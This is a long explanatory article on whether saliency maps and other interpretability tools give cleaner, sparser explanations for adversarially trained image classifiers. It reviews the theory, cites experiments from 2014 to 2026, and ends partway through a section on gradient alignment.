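# Do Interpretability Tools Work Better on Adversarially Trained Networks?

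## What is adversarial training, and what do interpretability tools try to show?

Adversarial training is a way to train a neural network so that small changes to its input, made to cause errors, do not change its answer. Researchers developed it to protect image classifiers against attack, and *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) still ranks it among the most successful defences. Interpretability is a separate field whose researchers build tools to show people what a network responds to and why it produced a given output.

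Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, remarked in passing that adversarial training had made the weights of a handwritten-digit classifier "more localized and interpretable". From 2018 onward, other researchers reported similar effects on the output of interpretability tools, beginning with cleaner saliency maps. The training objective contains no term for interpretability, so if these reports are right, any improvement in interpretability is a by-product.

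### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a network gets it wrong. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels correctly. Adding a faint pattern of noise leaves the photograph looking the same to a person, but the classifier now labels it "airliner". The classifier was trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

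The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attacker can change an image, and its meaning depends on how the change is measured. Under the L∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single number in the image. Under the L2 norm, it is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 4/255 lets an attacker shift every number by up to four of the 255 brightness steps. An L2 budget of 3 lets the attacker shift every number by about two steps, or shift nine numbers from one extreme to the other and leave the rest unchanged. Values of ε under the two norms are therefore not on the same scale, and a result for "ε = 3" is hard to interpret without knowing the norm.

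Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, to explain why such small changes matter. If the model has *n* inputs and its weights have average magnitude *m*, an attacker can raise the score by ε*mn* by moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The total effect grows with *n* even though each input moves by only ε, and images have very many inputs. Deep networks are not linear, but they are close enough to linear over short distances for the same attack to work, with the gradient in place of the weights.

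Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its effects mostly cancel out. Training on random noise also protects a network much less than training on adversarial examples. On adversarial images of digits, networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained with random noise made errors 86% to 90% of the time, compared with 17.9% for a network trained on adversarial examples.

### Training against the worst case

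The modern form of the method comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and *L* for the loss, a number that is high when the network is wrong. The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the perturbation within the budget ε that increases the loss most. The outer minimization is training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low on the perturbed images. When ε = 0, the formula reduces to standard training.

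Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The symbol α is the step size, and Π is a projection that returns the image to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale and seven steps of size 2. If a pixel's original value is 100, the attack might start at 107, a random point within the budget. If the gradient at that pixel is positive, raising the value increases the loss, so the step adds 2 and gives 109. That is outside the permitted range of 92 to 108, so the projection sets it back to 108. The attack updates every other value in the image the same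 way at the same time. After seven steps, the training algorithm adjusts the weights using the altered image and its true label. The next time the image comes up, the attack starts from a new random point.

The attack used in training needs to take several steps. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with a one-step attack and a large perturbation budget, the networks fitted the narrow set of examples that attack produces and had no resistance to multi-step PGD. The evidence that PGD comes close to the true worst case is experimental. When they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images, it kept reaching almost the same loss. A much worse perturbation could still exist where gradients do not lead.

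In this literature, a "robust" network is one that has been through adversarial training, and it may still misclassify half of all attacked images. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% after standard training. Under a 20-step PGD attack, its accuracy fell to 45.8%.

### The public robust models and their accuracy

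Adversarial training on ImageNet takes a lot of computing, since each weight update requires several extra gradient calculations. Most interpretability studies therefore download finished networks, either from Mądry's laboratory at MIT or from the collection that Salman and colleagues released. That collection covers several architectures and a range of perturbation budgets in both norms, all trained with a three-step attack. Its figures for ResNet-50, the architecture used most in these comparisons, show how much adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy.

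| Training of ResNet-50 | Budget ε | Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 75.80% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 0.5 | 73.16% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 1 | 70.43% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 3 | 62.83% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 5 | 56.13% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 1/255 | 72.05% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 4/255 | 63.86% |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 8/255 | 54.53% |

Small budgets reduce accuracy only slightly, and larger networks lose less than smaller ones. At an L2 budget of 3, accuracy drops by almost 17 percentage points for the small ResNet-18 and by about 8 for a ResNet-50 four times the usual width.

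In *SAM*, a study of saliency methods, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) report accuracies of 50.94% for a robust GoogLeNet and 56.25% for a robust ResNet-50, against 68.86% and 75.59% for the standard versions. They took the robust ResNet-50 from Mądry's group and trained the robust GoogLeNet themselves with the group's code. A gap this wide complicates any comparison of explanations, because the robust networks are wrong more often. Bansal and colleagues therefore used only 1,735 images that all four networks classified correctly, which makes the comparison fair but probably favours easy pictures.

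A network can be less accurate without having poorer internal representations. Salman and colleagues froze their ImageNet networks and trained only a new final layer for other tasks. On CIFAR-10, the standard ResNet-50 reached 78.16% accuracy, and the version adversarially trained at an L∞ budget of 4/255 reached 93.35%.

### The tools under test

A saliency map gives each pixel a score for how much it mattered to the output. The plain gradient map is the derivative of the class score with respect to each input value, so it measures how much a tiny change in that value would move the score. On standard networks these maps tend to look like scattered dots. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to copies of the image, typically about 50, computes a gradient map for each, and averages the maps.

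Integrated Gradients addresses a different defect, which is that a feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero because the network's output has levelled off. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) add up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the image itself, and multiply by the difference between the two. The resulting scores sum to the change in output between baseline and image.

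Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. It weights each channel's activation map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that channel, adds the weighted maps and discards negative values. The resulting heatmap is coarse, 14 × 14 cells in the paper's networks, so it marks a region without fine detail.

Feature visualization and representation inversion both produce new images. In feature visualization, a researcher optimizes an input until it strongly activates a chosen part of the network, such as a single unit (one neuron or one output channel of a convolutional layer). In representation inversion, the researcher records *g*(*x*), the activations that a real image *x* produces in some layer, and then adjusts a different starting image *x′* to make the distance ‖*g*(*x′*) − *g*(*x*)‖ as small as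 possible. If the result resembles *x*, the layer has kept the visible content of *x*. If the result still looks like the starting image, the layer produces nearly the same activations for two images that look clearly different to a person.

Labelling tools attach words to units. *Network Dissection* (2017) uses images in which people have outlined colours, textures, parts, objects and other concepts. For each unit, it finds the locations where the activation is in the top 0.5% and compares that area with each outlined concept. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. If a unit's best score passes a set threshold, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. Later tools, such as sparse autoencoders, look for features spread over many units.

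### Three meanings of "works better"

When people say a tool works better on robust networks, they may mean that its output looks more sensible to a person (plausibility), that it describes more accurately what the network actually uses (faithfulness), or that it helps a person predict the network's behaviour or fix its faults (usefulness). Much of the disagreement over adversarial training arises because people treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

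An explanation can look right and be unfaithful to the network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that several saliency methods produced nearly the same maps as before. Many of the maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked convincing although they carried little information about the network. Conversely, Smilkov and colleagues admit that the scattered dots in a plain gradient map may be accurate, because the network may depend on pixels that look random to a person.

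The other tools have the same weakness. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of a unit that responds to random static. The optimized image for that unit may be a plain grey square, unlike anything that normally activates it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that labeling a unit with a concept it matches doesn't show that the network uses the unit for that concept. Testing this would require removing the unit and seeing what changes.

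Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has the correct explanation to compare against. A common substitute is the deletion test, which blanks out the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how fast the network's confidence falls. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that these partly blanked pictures are unlike anything in the training data, so confidence may fall for that reason alone. Checking whether the map highlights the object is no more reliable, because the network may use other parts of the picture. In one of their pictures of a cabbage butterfly, the map also highlights the leaf, which the network may well have used.

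Measuring usefulness requires experiments with people, and the results are mixed. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps helped untrained users pick out the stronger of two networks even when both gave the same answers. Leavitt and Morcos cite two later studies that tested whether saliency maps help people predict what a network will do. One found no improvement, and the other found a weak one.

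### Robust and non-robust features

There is a theoretical reason to expect adversarial training to change more than how explanations look. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst change within the budget. To show that useful but non-robust features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 training images slightly so that a standard network assigned each to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the images with that class. The new labels looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give about 10%. They concluded that as long as networks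 rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Adversarial training discourages networks from relying on these features, which removes one obstacle to explanations that are both.

Later work has complicated this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue that some adversarial examples involve no feature of the data. They compared each attacked network with four others trained identically from different random starts. If a perturbation also shifted the other four networks' outputs, it had probably altered a real pattern in the data. If it caused errors only in the original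 network, they classed it as a bug, meaning a flaw specific to that network's weights. A sizable share of the perturbations from weak attacks on standard networks were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly manipulated data features.

Adversarial training protected against both kinds, so a cleaner map or visualization from a robust network could come from better features, fewer blind spots, or both. Crawford and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues had rebuilt the training images to contain only what a robust network responds to. Standard training on those images gave 2.0% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features.

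## Do saliency maps look cleaner on robust networks?

Gradient-based saliency maps look cleaner on adversarially trained image classifiers. Researchers have reported this for handwritten digits, everyday photographs and pictures of skin lesions, but mostly judged it by eye. The studies that quantified the difference measured how concentrated the scores are, which is only part of what makes a map look clean.

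### What the maps look like

The observation comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, a paper mainly about why robust networks lose accuracy. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's animal classes into broad groups such as "dog" and "bird". For each dataset, they compared standard training with adversarial training under the L∞ and L2 norms. The budgets on CIFAR-10 were 4/255 in L∞ and 0.314 in L2, and those on Restricted ImageNet were 0.005 in L∞ and 1 in L2. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel and displayed it as an image after only clipping extreme values and rescaling.

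The gradients followed edges and other visible features of the picture on the robust networks, but looked like noise on the standard ones. Tsipras and colleagues showed examples, including ten images chosen at random, but gave no score, and they called their experiments exploratory. The random choice makes it unlikely that they picked flattering cases. They rescaled the gradients for display, so readers can use the pictures to compare the gradients' patterns but not their sizes.

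A robust network is also less accurate, so its maps might look different only because it has learned less. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) trained eleven ResNet-18 networks on each of three datasets: nine adversarially, one in the standard way, and, as a control for this, one deliberately underfitted on unaltered images. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories, the underfitted network reached 69.04% accuracy, close to the 66.41% of a network adversarially trained at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and well below the standard network's 83.32%.

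Zhang and Zhu compared SmoothGrad maps, averaged over 100 noisy copies of each image, for standard and adversarially trained networks. They reported that only the adversarially trained networks produced sparse maps that follow the contours of objects. The standard networks' maps still looked noisy after averaging. They reached the same conclusion using plain gradient maps.

Zhang and Zhu also made maps for altered images. One alteration pushes every pixel value towards 0 or 1, which removes most texture but keeps outlines. Another repaints the photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which replaces the texture but keeps the overall shape. The robust networks' maps still followed the original object, while the standard networks' maps stayed noisy even on images with hardly any texture left. Zhang and Zhu judged the maps by eye, but they did measure accuracy on the repainted images.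 Of the Caltech-256 images that each network had classified correctly, the standard network still got 16.83% right after repainting, the underfitted one 9.75%, and the robust ones between 19.75% and 22.53%. This fits with robust networks depending more on shape, although the gap on this dataset is small.

Shape may matter less in medical images, where a diagnosis can depend on subtle changes in colour and texture. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) therefore tested adversarial training on skin lesions in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, on 2,400 photographs of melanomas, moles and benign keratoses, using L2 attacks. With plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the robust networks' maps were sharper and put most of the score inside the lesion. For a melanoma, the map highlighted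 regions of uneven colour, a common sign of the disease.

Here too the authors judged the maps themselves, and they looked only at correctly classified images. They also published failures, in which the robust network's map marked hairs or dark patches in the photograph, or was noisy. When they trained several networks identically except for the random seed, the maps for the same photograph differed noticeably. Comparing one standard network with one robust network can therefore mislead, because some of the difference may come from the seed.

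### Measuring how concentrated the scores are

A map is sparse when a few pixels hold most of the total score. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, measured this with the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality. They took the absolute scores of all *d* inputs, sorted them from smallest to largest as *v*₍₁₎, …, *v*₍d₎, and computed

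$$G(v) = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{v_{(k)}}{\|v\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

where ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the scores. Four pixels with equal scores give 0. Scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give 0.375, and a single non-zero score among the four gives 0.75. With many pixels, that last case approaches 1.

For comparison, they also trained networks in the standard way with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights and so drives many weights towards zero. The table shows how much each method raised the Gini index of Integrated Gradients maps on average, and how much it lowered accuracy, compared with a standard network. The last two datasets contain tabular data rather than images, and the models for them are logistic regressions.

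| Dataset | L∞ budget | Gini rise, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Gini rise, L1 penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.1 | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (email) | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

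On the image datasets, adversarial training increased the maps' sparsity several times as much as the L1 penalty did. In the logistic regressions, the two methods increased it about equally. So in a deep network, sparse maps do not simply follow from sparse weights. Chalasani and colleagues got similar increases in sparsity on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (0.06 and 0.08) with DeepSHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs by comparing activations with those for reference inputs.

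These are modest changes on a scale from 0 to 1. MNIST leaves little room for improvement, since most of each picture is black and even a standard network's map is sparse. The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 is small partly because the perturbation budget was small, an eighth of the 8/255 that Mądry and colleagues used.

Lunk and colleagues measured plain gradients instead, on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and on the public ResNet-50 models for ImageNet. As the L∞ budget grew, a larger share of the gradient values fell below a fixed threshold. That alone would not prove that the maps are sparser, because the share would also rise if every value shrank in proportion, and the rescaled map would then look exactly as before. They therefore added Hoyer sparsity, which does not depend on scale:

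$$H(x) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|x\|_1/\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{d}-1}$$

The sparsity score is 0 when all gradient values have the same magnitude and 1 when only one differs from zero. It rose with the L∞ budget. In small two-layer networks that distinguish frogs from ships, adversarial training raised it from about 0.12 to 0.2. Even in robust networks, very few gradient values were exactly zero, though most were extremely close to it.

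They also computed maps of a hummingbird photograph for two wrong classes, "goldfish" and "tennis ball". The robust networks' maps were again sparser and more structured than the standard network's. So, at least in this example, a clean map does not show that the network has found evidence for the class.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) report that adversarial training makes saliency maps sparser and also more stable when the input changes slightly, but can make them less stable relative to changes in the network's output. When they also smoothed the network's internal feature maps, people rated the resulting saliency maps more highly.

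### The effect of the norm and the budget

The rise in sparsity seems to depend on the norm of the attacks used in training. When Lunk and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with L2 attacks, the gradients became smaller, but their Hoyer sparsity hardly changed and fell slightly at larger attack budgets. Yet Margeloiu and colleagues also used L2 attacks to train their skin-lesion networks, and the saliency maps looked much cleaner.

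These results can both be right. The Gini index and Hoyer sparsity ignore where the pixels are, so shuffling a map's pixels would leave both numbers unchanged, though a person would notice at once. L2 training may gather the high scores on the object without reducing their number, which would make a map look better without changing its sparsity. None of these studies measured the spatial arrangement directly.

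On CIFAR-10, networks that Lunk and colleagues trained with a small L∞ budget had sparser gradients than standard networks and were about as accurate. Larger budgets do not always produce better-looking maps. For images of 224 × 224 pixels, Margeloiu and colleagues found the clearest maps at L2 budgets of roughly 3 to 5 and very noisy ones from 8 upwards. For one lesion, the map from the network trained at a budget of 1 mostly marked hairs, while maps from networks trained at larger budgets marked the lesion. A budget of 4 gave fairly clear maps for three lesions and a noisy one for a fourth.

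Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that each image may have its own best budget. Choosing budgets this way would be an awkward basis for explanations, because each budget produces a different network and the clearest map explains only the network it came from. Anyone who picks the budget by checking whether the map falls on the lesion has also decided in advance what the explanation should look like.

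Saliency maps also depend on the kind of attack used in training. Zhang and Zhu trained a network against attacks that slightly distort an image's geometry instead of changing its pixel values within a norm bound. The network resisted PGD attacks no better than a standard network, and its maps did not resemble those of the PGD-trained network.

### Attribution methods that change less

The improvement is clearest in methods that use the gradient at the pixels. Margeloiu and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM, which produced maps of only 7 × 7 cells in their network. The map from the network trained at a budget of 1.5 was confined to the lesion. The other robust networks' maps spread over the surrounding skin, and the researchers considered them generally uninformative.

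The occlusion maps here show how far the predicted probability fell when each 50 × 50 patch of the photograph was covered. Of the networks trained at budgets of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, only the last gave good maps for all the lesions shown. Grad-CAM worked best at 1.5, so it is hard to see a reliable benefit for either method. The comparison covers only a few images from one small dataset, so it is weak evidence about these methods in general.

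### Is adversarial training necessary?

Cleaner maps may not require adversarial training of the whole network. Margeloiu and colleagues took a robust skin-lesion network, froze its early layers and retrained the later ones in the standard way with a small learning rate. Retraining the last three of the network's five groups of layers raised accuracy by 3% over the fully robust network, though it remained below the standard network's. The maps also became less noisy. The researchers conjecture that the robust low-level features in the early layers make the maps coherent, and that the later layers can combine those features in whatever way improves accuracy.

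Robustness from another source can have a similar effect on gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested randomized smoothing, which replaces a network *f* with its average output over noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+z)\big]$$

Here *z* is random noise and σ sets its strength. Unlike adversarial training, this method mathematically guarantees that the prediction stays the same within a certain L2 distance of the image. The underlying network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures with added noise and no adversarial examples.

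Kaur and colleagues compared generated images rather than saliency maps. They started from a photograph and took 300 gradient steps to raise the score of another class, staying within an L2 distance of 40 from the original. On a standard network, the result looked like the photograph with noise added. On a smoothed network, as on an adversarially trained one, it looked like the target class. Strong smoothing noise (σ = 1) tended to produce a single coherent object, while weak noise (σ = 0.25) produced parts of the object scattered over the picture. Images from a smoothed network that had also been adversarially trained looked about as good as those from smoothing alone.

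This is good evidence that adversarial training is not the only way to get gradients that people can recognize. But some of the improvement may come from averaging rather than from how the network was trained. At each step, Kaur and colleagues averaged the gradients from 20 noisy copies of the image, which is the same calculation that produces a SmoothGrad map of the underlying network. Images made with one copy per step were only slightly less developed, but this doesn't rule out an effect of averaging, because 300 steps with fresh noise still average over many copies.

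The effect also works in reverse. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have gradients that match human perception, and the classifiers became more robust.

### Vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and combine information from them using a mechanism called attention, so researchers often inspect their attention patterns as well as their gradients. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on low-frequency and high-frequency image corruptions. The model's visual attention changed, but its sparse internal representations did not change fundamentally. Corruptions such as blurring are not worst-case perturbations within a norm,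 so this result is only indirect evidence about the kind of training that gave convolutional networks cleaner maps.

Smoothing has been tested more directly. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025) replicates a study of denoised diffusion smoothing, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a separate generative model before passing the image to the transformer. It supports the original finding that this makes vision transformers more robust and easier to interpret. As with the smoothed ResNet-50, the method does not involve adversarial training.

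## Why does adversarial training make input gradients sparser and closer to the image?

Explanations of the cleaner saliency maps usually begin with a linear classifier because its input gradient is its weight vector, so any change adversarial training makes to the weights appears directly in the map. The linear case explains sparsity under L∞ attacks well. The map's resemblance to the image needs a separate argument, and both arguments hold only approximately in deep networks.

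### A linear classifier under attack

A linear classifier chooses between two classes, +1 and −1, by the sign of a weighted sum of the input features. Its margin on an example is that sum multiplied by the correct label, so a positive margin means a correct answer. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, an L∞ attacker shifts every feature by ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. The margin falls by ε‖*w*‖₁ in total, where the L1 norm ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

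Suppose ε is 0.1, one strong feature has a mean of 1 in the direction of the correct label, and a hundred weak features have a mean of 0.05 each.

| Weights | L1 norm | Average margin | Average margin under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the strong feature only | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 on the strong feature, 0.2 on each weak one | 21 | 2 | −0.1 |

A weak feature with weight 0.2 adds 0.01 to the ordinary margin, so standard training uses all hundred weak features. An attack on the same feature subtracts 0.02, twice what the feature adds, so adversarial training uses only features with a mean above ε. The robust classifier's saliency map therefore has one non-zero entry, compared with 101 for the standard classifier.

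Chalasani and colleagues prove a version of this for training itself, in one-layer models with a convex loss and a feature that is independent of the others within each class. If the feature's weight already has the right sign, an average update increases the size of the weight by at most *c*(*a* − ε), where *a* is the feature's mean in the direction of the label and *c* is the average slope of the loss, which is never negative. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the weight of any feature with *a* below ε, and shrinks it more the further *a* is below ε. The theorem covers a single update, not the final weights. If a weak feature's weight is exactly zero, an update moves it away from zero, so such weights may fluctuate near zero instead of staying there.

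For the same models, Chalasani and colleagues show that adversarial training is identical to standard training with a penalty meant to keep explanations stable. Integrated Gradients can be used to score how much each input feature contributes to the change in loss between an example and an altered copy. The penalty is the largest total of these scores, ignoring signs, that any altered copy within the budget can produce.

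The best defence against L2 attacks, by contrast, gives the weak features small weights but keeps all hundred of them. An L2 attack lowers the margin by ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector, and the average example is furthest from the decision boundary when the weights are proportional to the feature means. In the example above, those weights are 1 for the strong feature and 0.05 for each weak one. The average example's L2 distance to the boundary is then 1.12, compared with 1 for the strong feature alone and 0.89 for the classifier with weights of 0.2.

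### From weights to gradients

A deep network has a different gradient at every image, but over short distances its loss is close to linear. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) use this to estimate how much damage an attack can do:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)\;\approx\; L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_{*}$$

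The dual norm ‖·‖\* of the gradient is the largest increase in the loss, to first order, that an input change of size 1 can produce. For L∞ attacks it is the L1 norm of the gradient, and for L2 attacks it is the L2 norm. Adversarial training is therefore roughly like standard training with a penalty on the size of the input gradient. Some researchers apply that penalty directly instead.

Training against L∞ attacks pushes the network to concentrate its gradient on a few pixels, but training against L2 attacks does not, because the two penalties use different norms of the gradient. For example, the four-pixel gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have an L2 norm of 1, so an L2 attack does equal damage with either. Their L1 norms are 1 and 2, so an L∞ attack does twice as much damage with the second.

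This also explains why, in Chalasani and colleagues' comparison, an L1 penalty on the weights did about as well as adversarial training only in logistic regressions, where the weights directly determine the gradient. Adversarial training penalizes the gradient itself, even in a deep network, where the weights determine it less directly.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the approximation on CIFAR-10 with small convolutional networks. They trained some networks on adversarial examples and others with a direct penalty on the gradient. With the budgets on a common scale, the two methods gave nearly the same gradient sizes, accuracy and vulnerability to attack. Training with seven-step PGD gave similar curves, although the approximation describes only a single small step.

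One of their findings seems to contradict the argument about norms. The average L1 and L2 norms of the gradient stayed almost exactly proportional across training methods. Hoyer sparsity depends only on the ratio of these two norms, so it should hardly have changed either, yet Lunk and colleagues found that it rises under L∞ training. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the increase from 0.12 to 0.2 in Lunk and colleagues' two-layer networks corresponds to a fall of only about 9% in the ratio, which would be hard to see in a plot of the two norms. Random Gaussian noise of the same dimension would score about 0.21, so by this measure the robust networks' gradients were sparser than the standard networks' but no sparser than noise.

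The approximation is also limited because training controls the gradient only at the training images, while people mostly want explanations for new ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, even after PGD training.

The penalty applies to the gradient of the loss, but many saliency maps show the gradient of one class score. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without any change in its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the image to every class score changes the gradient of every score, but the softmax step, which turns scores into probabilities, cancels the addition. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* argues that robust classifiers resist such manipulation because the attacks used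 to train them depend on the gradients. But those attacks use the gradient of the loss, which this addition doesn't change, so the argument doesn't rule it out. Adversarial training does make class-score maps cleaner in practice, so something beyond the penalty must constrain those gradients.

### Choosing among equally accurate classifiers

Lunk and colleagues offer the most developed theory of sparsity. They start by writing the adversarial loss as the ordinary loss plus a second term, an identity that is exact for certain losses. Suppose a network's output *f*(*x*) lies between 0 and 1 and the loss is its distance from the label, which is 0 or 1. For an image with label 0, the ordinary loss is *f*(*x*), and an attacker can raise it to the highest value of *f* within the budget ε. The second term is therefore the gap between that highest value and *f*(*x*). For label 1, it is the gap between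 *f*(*x*) and the lowest value. The average gap divided by ε is a form of total variation, a measure of how much a function rises and falls. As ε shrinks, it approaches the average dual norm of the gradient.

The theorem covers single-hidden-layer networks that minimize the ordinary loss, plus ε times this total variation, plus weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights). Lunk and colleagues let the amount of data and the number of neurons grow without limit while ε and the weight decay shrink to zero at linked rates. For example, with *n* training examples, one could use *n* neurons and set both ε and the weight-decay coefficient to *n*^(−1/3). They prove that the trained networks, or at least a subsequence of them, then converge to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. If several classifiers achieve that loss, the limit is one that minimizes the average dual norm of the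 gradient plus a measure of the function's complexity. For L∞ attacks, the dual norm is the L1 norm, and minimizing it favours sparse gradients.

In this limit, adversarial training only selects among equally accurate boundaries, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with points in a square whose central region contains both labels in equal proportion, so every boundary through the region is equally accurate. Standard training produced a very wiggly boundary there. Training against L∞ attacks produced a short, smooth one made largely of horizontal and vertical stretches, where the gradient depends on only one of the two inputs. Training against L2 attacks also produced a short, smooth boundary, but it ran roughly diagonally, so the gradient depended on both inputs.

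Measurements on real images support the same conclusion. In ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, training with even small L∞ budgets clearly lowered the L1 norm of the gradients, and the results barely varied across five random seeds. A lower L1 norm alone does not show sparsity, because L2 training lowered it too. Changing the weight decay in standard training barely changed Hoyer sparsity. In the networks that distinguish frogs from ships, minimizing the total-variation objective directly gave a Hoyer sparsity of 0.22, slightly above the 0.2 from ordinary adversarial training. This supports treating the two objectives as close substitutes, even though these experiments used cross-entropy loss, for which the exact identity does not hold.

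The theorem doesn't yet cover the networks people use. It applies to networks with one hidden layer and two classes, and it assumes that training finds the minimum or comes very close. Its budget shrinks to zero, while the public ImageNet networks have fixed budgets and lose up to 21 percentage points of accuracy. Lunk and colleagues expect the result to extend to deep residual networks but haven't proved it. A small L1 norm also doesn't determine which pixels have the large values, so the theorem doesn't explain why a map would look like the object.

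### Why the gradient might resemble the image

One early explanation of the resemblance came from Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. They measure how well an image *x* lines up with the gradient *g* of its class score by

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|\langle x,g\rangle|}{\|g\|}$$

where ⟨*x*, *g*⟩ multiplies the two pixel by pixel and adds up the products. The alignment α equals the length of *x* times the absolute cosine of the angle between *x* and *g*.

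In a linear classifier with no bias term, α equals the L2 distance from the image to the decision boundary. The score is ⟨*x*, *g*⟩, and moving along *g* brings it to zero fastest, changing it by ‖*g*‖ per unit of distance, so the boundary lies |⟨*x*, *g*⟩|/‖*g*‖ away. If *x* = (3, 4) and *g* = (1, 0), the distance is 3. If *g* points in the same direction as *x*, the distance is 5, the maximum for this image. Making such a classifier more robust at *x* therefore means turning its gradient towards *x* or directly away from it.

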